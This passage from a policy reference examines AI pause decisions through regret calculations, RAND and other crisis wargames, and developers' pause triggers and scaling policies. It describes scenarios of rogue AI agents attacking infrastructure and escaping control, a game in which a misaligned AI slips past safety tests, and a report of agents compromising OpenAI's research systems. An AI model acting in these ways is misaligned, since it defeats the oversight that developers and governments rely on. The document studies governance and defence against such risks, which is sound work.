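Several strategists say their proposals hold up in most futures. Sullivan and Feldman list computing power, advanced manufacturing, basic research, energy, risk management and alliances as useful in most of their worlds. That is probably true, but new power supplies and factories take years to build. If superintelligence is two years away, an investment that matures in five will not be ready when it arrives. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that some worlds leave less time for safety work than others.

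*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller compare this to the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic when it seems to be falling behind.

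AGI Rideout works well against a rival that continues after an American pause, because it reduces what the rival can gain from its lead, which might also make pausing easier. It does less about a dangerous model inside an American company, because it deliberately doesn't try to change the pace of development. A country that has only begun to build its defences when the rival's breakthrough comes may feel more exposed than before, because it now knows exactly what it lacks.

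Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt AI development before deciding whether to use them. They argue that people who disagree about extinction can still want this, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models. Their proposal is close to "prepare to pause" in the table and has the same weakness. They expect building these means to take months or more, even if leaders began tomorrow. They also note that someone could abuse the power to halt AI for authoritarian ends, which is a drawback even if the danger never comes.

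A rough calculation shows that a less effective measure can be worth more if it is ready sooner. Suppose the danger is certain to appear within three years and is equally likely in every month. A measure that takes 18 months to build will be ready in time in half of those cases, and one that takes six months will be ready in about 83%. If the slower measure is worth 100 once it is ready and the faster one is worth 70, their expected values are 50 and about 58. If the danger is instead certain to appear within one year, again with equal likelihood in every month, the slower measure is worth nothing and the faster one is worth 35. A planner who ranks measures only by how well they work when finished would start with the slower one, even though it has the lower expected value in both cases.

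Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI could be as little as one or two years away, so they want governments to raise awareness, study the risks and develop policy at the same time. This wastes some effort if early research shows that a policy won't work, but it avoids the worse problem of finishing the research after the policy is needed.

A developer can carry out some measures much sooner than a government can. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches and Anthropic's 14-day wait didn't need a treaty, and both make sense whether or not a rival does the same. But they cover only the developer's own systems, so they can't replace slower work on agreements and verification.

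The board can also change its list of options. Suppose it instead pauses briefly right away and uses the time to finish preparing, and that this scores 65 if the rival follows, 30 if the rival continues and 70 if there is no danger. The regrets are 25, 10 and 30. The new option is not the best in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is 30, compared with 60 for late preparation and 50 for pausing alone.

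## What crisis exercises with officials and companies show

The payoffs in a regret table are guesses about how people will behave in situations that few of them have faced. Organisers of crisis exercises put officials or executives in simulated versions of these situations and record what the participants try to do, what they disagree about and what they find they lack. RAND has run many such exercises on advanced AI.

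### Two hours as the president's advisers

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND's "Day After" exercise method works for AI. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's.

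In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff have drafted, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they advise again. They then review their first decisions. Some groups also consider what the government could have done before the crisis began.

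RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that recommends an offer to China in the first turn gets the same second turn as a group that recommends sabotage. This makes runs easy to compare, but the method can't show whether a rival would follow an American pause, because RAND has scripted the rival's moves.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several runs to identify the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wished already existed. Girven, who works on the programme, says its aim is preparedness rather than prediction. By autumn 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players per run.

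### When the other side seems about to win

The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to the argument about rivals. In it, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its own model has crossed what it considers the AGI threshold, and asks the government for direct support.

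*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario exercise. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that would help American AI but make the military relationship with China less stable. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

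Everyone in a run heard the same briefing, so much of this difference must have come from beliefs that players brought with them. Before a meeting, a board could ask each member how long a company would benefit from reaching some capability first. It would probably learn a good deal about how members will vote on a pause, and could then argue about that belief directly.

The scenario steers players away from a pause, though, because China is already racing and the American company has come for help. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. To rehearse a pause, RAND would need a scenario in which the company reports alarming test results as well as a breakthrough.

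*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on six sessions held in 2025, describes another scenario, called Cyber Surprise. At the start, China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in software, and American spies are suddenly losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it. The AI may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

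Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Yet the players had no reliable intelligence on what the Chinese system could do, or even on how far comparable American models had progressed.

The "use it or lose it" argument depends on how much access would be lost by waiting, as an invented example shows. Suppose sabotage is worth 100 if Beijing launched the attacks and −100 if it didn't, and there is a 60% chance that it did. Acting now is then worth 20 on average. If a week's investigation would identify the attacker, and a fraction *f* of the access would survive that week, waiting is worth 60*f* on average. So waiting is better if more than a third of the access would survive. A player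 who says "use it or lose it" is treating *f* as close to zero, but intelligence officers could at least try to estimate it.

The players' reaction gives some support to the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state about to lose the race has a reason to attack first. The players were mostly Americans imagining an American loss, but Chinese officials could reason the same way if an American company pulled far ahead. RAND has since built a game, Breakwater, to study when either country might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

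### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

In the exercise Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, a cyberattack takes over driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

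Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China near Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about the culprit in the first turn could have ruined the right response in the second.

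Under time pressure, players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are robust options in the sense used for scenario sets.

All four groups wanted to shut down compromised machines, but players in each group doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first, or how to reach the many companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. They thought the United States had not planned for this. Some wanted physical switches built into the machines, in case an attacker had already taken over the software. By the second turn, players were discussing options ranging from isolating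 one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

In every run, some players also argued that only AI could defend against attacks by AI, and they wanted a plan to keep research going during the crisis. Players in the same meetings therefore wanted both to switch machines off and to keep some AI developers working. A real government would face this conflict if it ordered a general pause after an incident, because the order would also stop the people building the defences. Deciding in advance which work may continue would avoid an argument during the crisis.

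Attribution was a problem in other scenarios too. In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up anger in the United States about lost jobs and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. The repetition is weaker evidence than it seems that attribution would be hard in a real crisis, because the designers chose plots in which the culprit was hard to identify. The games do show how uncertainty about the culprit can delay a response.

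### A national champion and its open rival

Three exercises in 2026 used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers.

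In one scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. Ministers also have no independent way to measure the danger, so they rely on the developer's risk assessments, which may be biased.

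In the second turn, another company releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar way to control a model that anyone can download.

The calculation for a pause with a rival applies here with small changes. Let *r* be the chance that criminals would do the same damage with another model if the government restricted FlowGPT. Assume the loss from the attacks is still 19 times the loss from a needless restriction. In the first turn, when *r* is close to zero, the government should restrict FlowGPT if it thinks the danger is at least 5% likely. If the open model raises *r* to 90%, that threshold rises to about 34%. Protecting hospitals and power stations helps against both models, and an early restriction that delays the attacks gives more time to do it.

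The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. Players thought specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning or silence, which governments tend to choose in emergencies.

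### Games in which someone plays the rival

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, separate teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. A team can therefore respond to another team's pause or cheat on an agreement. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

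In the exercises, races usually developed. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They tended to support their own governments, and teams constantly stole one another's models and methods. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety.

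Two of the patterns bear on the argument that stopping gives rivals the lead. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so nobody gained a lasting monopoly. When one side seemed to be winning, the other often used military force to keep it from deploying its system. If either pattern held in reality, a lead would be worth less than the argument assumes.

The facilitators became much more worried about AI races, especially that fear of a rival's AI could start a war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", particularly under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states. Good outcomes almost always needed coordination between competitors.

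These findings come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, collected by a specialist in interviewing experts, and not from a count of what happened in each game. The game's designers wanted to explore conditions like an AI race and raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that players raced and that the results were alarming. How often teams arrive together depends partly on how the rules award progress. The frequent cheating is more informative because players could have kept their promises, though they risked only losing a game.

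The AI Futures Project runs a longer game, of six hours or more, in which someone also plays the AI systems. That player draws the AIs' goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The outcome depends heavily on which government wants to stop.

One player has described two sessions that show this. In the first, as in Plan A, the American government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China wanted different terms but couldn't get even Brazil, an economic partner, to support them, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

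In the second session, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer a front-runner that didn't take the danger seriously and didn't need a deal. American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

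Two sessions are too few to estimate how often any outcome occurs, but they are a useful correction to the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the front-runner has more reason to pause than the laggard. That holds only if the front-runner believes in the danger. In the second session, the organisers had designed the front-runner not to believe in it, and the laggard's caution achieved nothing.

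### What companies rehearse

Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. The attack could come from a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or from a criminal who finds a new use for a model already on sale. Several people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*.

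An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams at the company discuss and work through a range of situations, but added, "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable". That is the right way to treat a scenario. Many of the other insiders Axios heard from, however, consider a major incident inevitable. They may be right, but people who spend months imagining a disaster in detail are also likely to overestimate its probability.

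The Axios article, also published by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), describes planning aimed largely at politics. The companies expect Democrats to move quickly against AI after such an event, and are trying to educate members of Congress now to influence the laws that follow. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies have an obvious interest in this preparation, but it doesn't help them decide beforehand whether to stop the model and who can give the order.

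In June 2024, American officials, AI developers and security firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants concluded that they would need a different plan than for an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

A later US Army exercise brought executives from 14 technology companies together with Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The scenario is set in 2027, and an adversary uses AI to attack military networks in waves that adapt to the defences, arguably faster than people can respond. According to Breaking Defense, Brandon Pugh, the Army's main cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the right amount of human involvement might differ in wartime. A commander under that kind of attack would be reluctant to switch off a defensive AI, even if it had started to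 behave oddly.

### Who was in the room

The people in an exercise may differ from the people who would decide in a real crisis. RAND chose its players for Robot Insurgency partly by inviting officials who had worked on AI or shown interest in it, and partly by following its own experts' recommendations. Smith and colleagues report the mix of players in each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
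|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 places went to people who had worked in government. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, so it is much weaker evidence than the fourth about how a real committee would behave. The published findings mostly combine all four runs. A future report could easily compare what the officials and analysts wanted.

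Agreement among four groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. If only half of all such groups would try to shut the machines down, all four would still do so about one time in 16. The groups also weren't fully independent, since they heard nearly the same briefing and discussed options that RAND had drafted.

RAND has begun to combine results from more games. Its 2026 report on loss of control covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, with five scenarios that include Cyber Surprise, an energy crisis in Europe and one called Remote Control. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, RAND's report on 26 games about economic disruption, found that players had no easy answer to whether to slow AI down at home while China carried on. Some games may be counted in both reports, because their dates overlap and both include a scenario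 called Business and Civil Society. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then had people check the result.

A need that emerges in several different scenarios deserves more weight than one that emerges repeatedly in the same scenario. Players faced criminals in the European exercises, a race in Two Moonshots and mass unemployment in the economic games, and all three groups found that governments needed to judge AI systems for themselves.

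The simulated rival is the weakest part of most exercises. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about a conflict over Taiwan in which Americans played the Chinese side. The organisers warned that mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do, might explain one of that team's decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Such players will find it harder still to play a member of China's Politburo.

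Organisers could recruit specialists on China, or Chinese players where politics allows. Some are trying AI instead. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which the same institute had an AI system play the hostile state in an Arctic crisis, against defence attachés from NATO countries, to test whether it could behave credibly. A model can play hundreds of times without tiring, but it learned how states behave largely from what people have written about them, including what those people got wrong.

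These weaknesses matter less for some findings than for others. If officials look for a list of vulnerable systems and there isn't one, that finding holds even if the plot is far-fetched and the players are junior. A group's decision to sabotage a Chinese model is only a clue to what a real committee might do, and China's next move in a scripted exercise is no evidence about China. A board that worries about a rival should therefore use exercises to find out what the board itself is missing, and estimate the rival's behaviour from the rival's record.

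### Vietnam in 1964, influenza in 2019

A correct finding is useful only if someone acts on it. In September 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a war game called SIGMA II-64 to explore what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force. In the game, bombing didn't break the North's will. North Vietnam sent more troops south and drew the American side into a growing ground war.

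In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and by the end of the year it had more than 180,000 troops in the South. Senior officials had seen a fairly good preview of the war in the SIGMA II-64 war game and went ahead anyway. Those who favoured bombing could object that Americans had played North Vietnam and American umpires had decided what the bombs achieved. That was a fair reason not to rely on the result, but an equally good reason to doubt their own confidence that bombing would work. People also remember SIGMA II-64 because it came true, and a fair test of war games would have to include those that turned out to be wrong.

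From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and reached the United States through travellers returning to Chicago. In the scenario, 110 million Americans became ill and 586,000 died. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states couldn't get clear answers about supplies, and the country couldn't quickly make enough protective equipment. A draft report listed these problems in October 2019. Covid-19 appeared within about two months, and the United States had many of the same problems in 2020.

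The exercise assumed the wrong virus but correctly identified the shortage of masks. This supports the view that exercises are better at finding gaps than at predicting events. But the government had only a few months to act on the draft, and building new factories and stockpiles takes much longer. An AI developer that learns in an exercise that it can't stop its own agents within an hour may also have no more than a few months to fix the problem before it needs to stop them.

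Some exercises have led to changes. In 1997 a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to break into Pentagon computer networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. By the end of 1998 the Defense Department had a new task force to defend its networks, partly because of the exercise and partly because of a real intrusion early that year. Unlike in SIGMA II-64, nobody could blame the umpires for the result, because the team had actually broken in. A developer can get similar evidence by ordering a test shutdown of a running model without warning the staff, and timing it.

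The AI exercises have no comparable record yet. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, and in September 2026 the American side announced a channel for AI incidents. But the idea was obvious and others had proposed similar ones, so the timing doesn't show that the exercises had any influence.

RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with groups that have some of the missing capabilities, such as a fast way to identify the attacker, to see which ones help. It could study pauses similarly by randomly assigning groups to two versions of Two Moonshots. In one version, China has privately offered to stop if America does, and in the other it hasn't. If groups with the offer recommended a race as often as groups without it, the players' belief that the rival won't stop would have had little effect on their decision.

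## Triggers and conditional commitments for release and pause

Officials in the European exercises wanted governments to settle thresholds before a crisis. A trigger attaches an action to a threshold. Frontier developers have had triggers in their safety policies since 2023, and in August 2026 OpenAI had to act on one.

### From a scenario to a rule

A board that has worked through a scenario may agree to pause "if the model gets too good at hacking". Two directors could still read the same test results and disagree about whether that has happened. To turn the agreement into a rule, the board has to name the sign staff will watch for, the threshold, the evidence required, who decides, what stops, and what allows a restart.

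Here is an invented rule with all six parts. If the model breaks into three of ten well-defended test networks without human help, and a second team gets the same result, the head of security suspends all work that gives the model internet access. The work resumes once outside testers have tried for two weeks to break out of the new test environment and failed.

Actual rules are less complete. The table compares OpenAI's 30-minute rule, its "Critical" level for hacking as described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and one promise from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

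| | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | OpenAI's Critical level | Anthropic's promise when it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | An alert from the monitoring system | Hacking tests and experts' assessments | The model's research ability and competitors' progress |
| Threshold | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | The model could replace the company's researchers, or AI progress speeds up dramatically, and no competitor is close |
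| Evidence | Staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | OpenAI can't rule the ability out | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model |
| Who decides | The safety, security and research teams | OpenAI | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What stops | The activity behind the alert | Work on the model that doesn't yet meet stricter security controls | Development and deployment, "as needed" |
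| Restart | None in the announcement | The work meets the controls | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or the end of a significant lead |

The evidence row determines what happens when results are unclear, which is most of the time. Under the expected-loss rule from the start of this reference, a board that pauses only when it is 90% sure of the danger acts as if a needless pause were nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's wording instead places the burden of proof on showing that the danger is absent. It restricted work on Astra on 7 August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical ability, and did not conclude that the model had this ability until 1 September.

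### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a specified capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. In a footnote, however, Anthropic allowed that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

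Even the modest promises were fiddly to keep. Anthropic (2026) lists its mistakes from the first year on its policy updates page. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The company had also wanted tests to give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold, but its methods couldn't predict that safety margin with any confidence. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three.

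In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level for the first time. The same month it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users misusing a model and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal one. That may well be right, but it is awkward that the company could rewrite the requirement in the month it had to meet it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether it was fixing a mistake or making the standard easier to meet for its own convenience.

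### Why version 3 dropped the promise

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

It had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the uncertain evidence didn't persuade any of them.

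American politics had meanwhile moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness, and the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

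Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not others do the same. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and will grade its own progress on them. The stricter measures, such as security that would withstand well-resourced attackers, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

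The company has revised the policy four times since. In April it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it changed the threshold for automated research, on which most of the promises about competitors depend.

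A model crosses that research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its former pace and automated research is probably part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

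In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not count if they only kept overall progress steady by making up for something else that was slowing it, however much slower progress would have been without them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it. That finding cannot show that the line has been crossed, because crossing it requires progress to be twice as fast as before.

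### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 covers three situations. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the research threshold.

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
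2. **Competitors have strong safeguards.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that same argument. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.
3. **A competitor does one thing better.** A competitor has adopted a measure that is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same for similar effort or less. It will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

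None of these covers the case this reference began with, in which a developer has worrying evidence about its model and a less careful rival is a few months behind. The policy doesn't define "soon", but on most readings such a rival will have a comparable model soon, so Anthropic isn't in the lead. The second promise doesn't apply either, because the rival's safeguards are weak and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise, even if all the others are careful.

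Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases like this. If it judges the risk from AI systems like its own to be high, and goes ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning about competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules require Anthropic to explain a decision to continue, but a company determined to continue could meet them all.

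The other two large developers wrote their clauses in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's conditions after the fact, but almost nothing in Google DeepMind's clause, because it specifies neither a triggering event nor a minimum level of protection.

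### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic's argument for conditional promises starts from the claim that total risk depends on every developer. That is true, but as the earlier example of two independent systems showed, a careful company that keeps developing its system still adds its own risk to its rival's, unless finishing first prevents the risk from its rival.

The argument also assumes that rivals would continue with weak safeguards. The policy gives no probability for this forecast, which depends on the rival. OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest competitor, paused some of its own training within six months of the rewrite, so it was capable of stopping.

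The next claim is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That would happen if the pause lasted longer than the pausing developer's lead. The policy does not distinguish short pauses from long ones, and this objection would not have applied to a promise limited to short pauses.

Anthropic expects that if responsible developers stop, they will lose their ability to do safety research. This concern applies to a long pause, because the research depends on revenue and on having a frontier model to study. The evidence suggests that developers keep that ability during a short pause. When OpenAI tightened its security, it moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Anthropic's delay in November let it shift staff to security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

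Amodei also wants to stay near the front to encourage what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure then leads other companies to adopt it. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own.

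In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but not the conclusion. He argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so pushes others to do both. He also argues that a company can set an example from second place. If he is right, a company that loses its lead by pausing would lose much less influence than assumed in the policy. The example also has to be good, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's best practice still badly inadequate.

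There is still a case for version 3. Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, and it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy. Rivals and governments learn more from a weak promise that a company keeps than from a strong one that everyone expects it to break. But Anthropic removed this trigger before it had been tested on any model, which shows how little a voluntary trigger binds anyone once it becomes burdensome.

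### Safeguards of nine, seven and four

Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and each may relax to the level of its laxest rival. The first two can drop to 4 and the third has no reason to rise, so all three end at 4 without breaking a rule. Requiring each to stay "more protective than the rival", as OpenAI's clause does, changes little if any margin is enough, because the first two could settle at 4.1. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would limit this decline more, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

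A clause can also raise safeguards. If each developer promises to keep its safeguards at 9 provided that the other two verifiably do the same, and otherwise stays at 4, there are two stable outcomes. One is that all three stay at 9, because a developer that drops below 9 frees the other two from their promises and loses the benefit of their restraint. The other is that all three stay at 4, because a developer that moves to 9 alone takes on the burden of stronger safeguards without binding either rival, since each rival's promise depends on both of the other developers.

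Some invented payoffs illustrate what keeps each outcome stable. Each developer gets 10 a month when all are at 9 and 6 a month when all are at 4. A developer alone at 9 gets 2. One that secretly drops to 4 while the others stay at 9 gets 12 until they notice, and 6 afterwards. Over two years, an honest developer earns 240, and one that cheats unnoticed for *m* months earns 144 + 6*m*. Cheating therefore earns more than honesty only if it stays hidden for more than 16 months. But if three hidden months were enough to win a lasting advantage worth another 100, a cheater would earn 262, and the agreement would need either much faster detection or a smaller advantage to deter cheating.

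Getting from 4 to 9 is harder. If the other two developers will either both follow or both stay put, a developer can expect to gain by moving first only if it thinks they are more than 50% likely to follow. A single rival that is 70% likely to follow would meet that threshold, but two rivals that are each 70% likely to follow, and decide independently, will both follow only 49% of the time. This is a problem for Anthropic's second promise, which depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor. The developers could lower the threshold by moving in small steps, say to 5 and then to 6, because the first mover loses less if nobody follows a small step.

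They would also need a reviewer with inside access to more than one company, and METR could fill that role. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards in 2026, and in October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's pauses are the best record so far of triggers in use. They began with an emergency that no threshold covered. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down the service in which models run code during training, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. It soon restored the service with tight restrictions. A two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment followed.

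On 7 August, OpenAI invoked the Critical threshold from a framework it had first published in December 2023, well before any model came near that threshold. The company stopped any work involving Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements and let the rest continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the administration depended on OpenAI's goodwill to find out.

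The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, before the run resumed, the company strengthened isolation for code that models write, added barriers between training systems and the internet, widened monitoring, and raised its standards for evidence that a model behaves as intended. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

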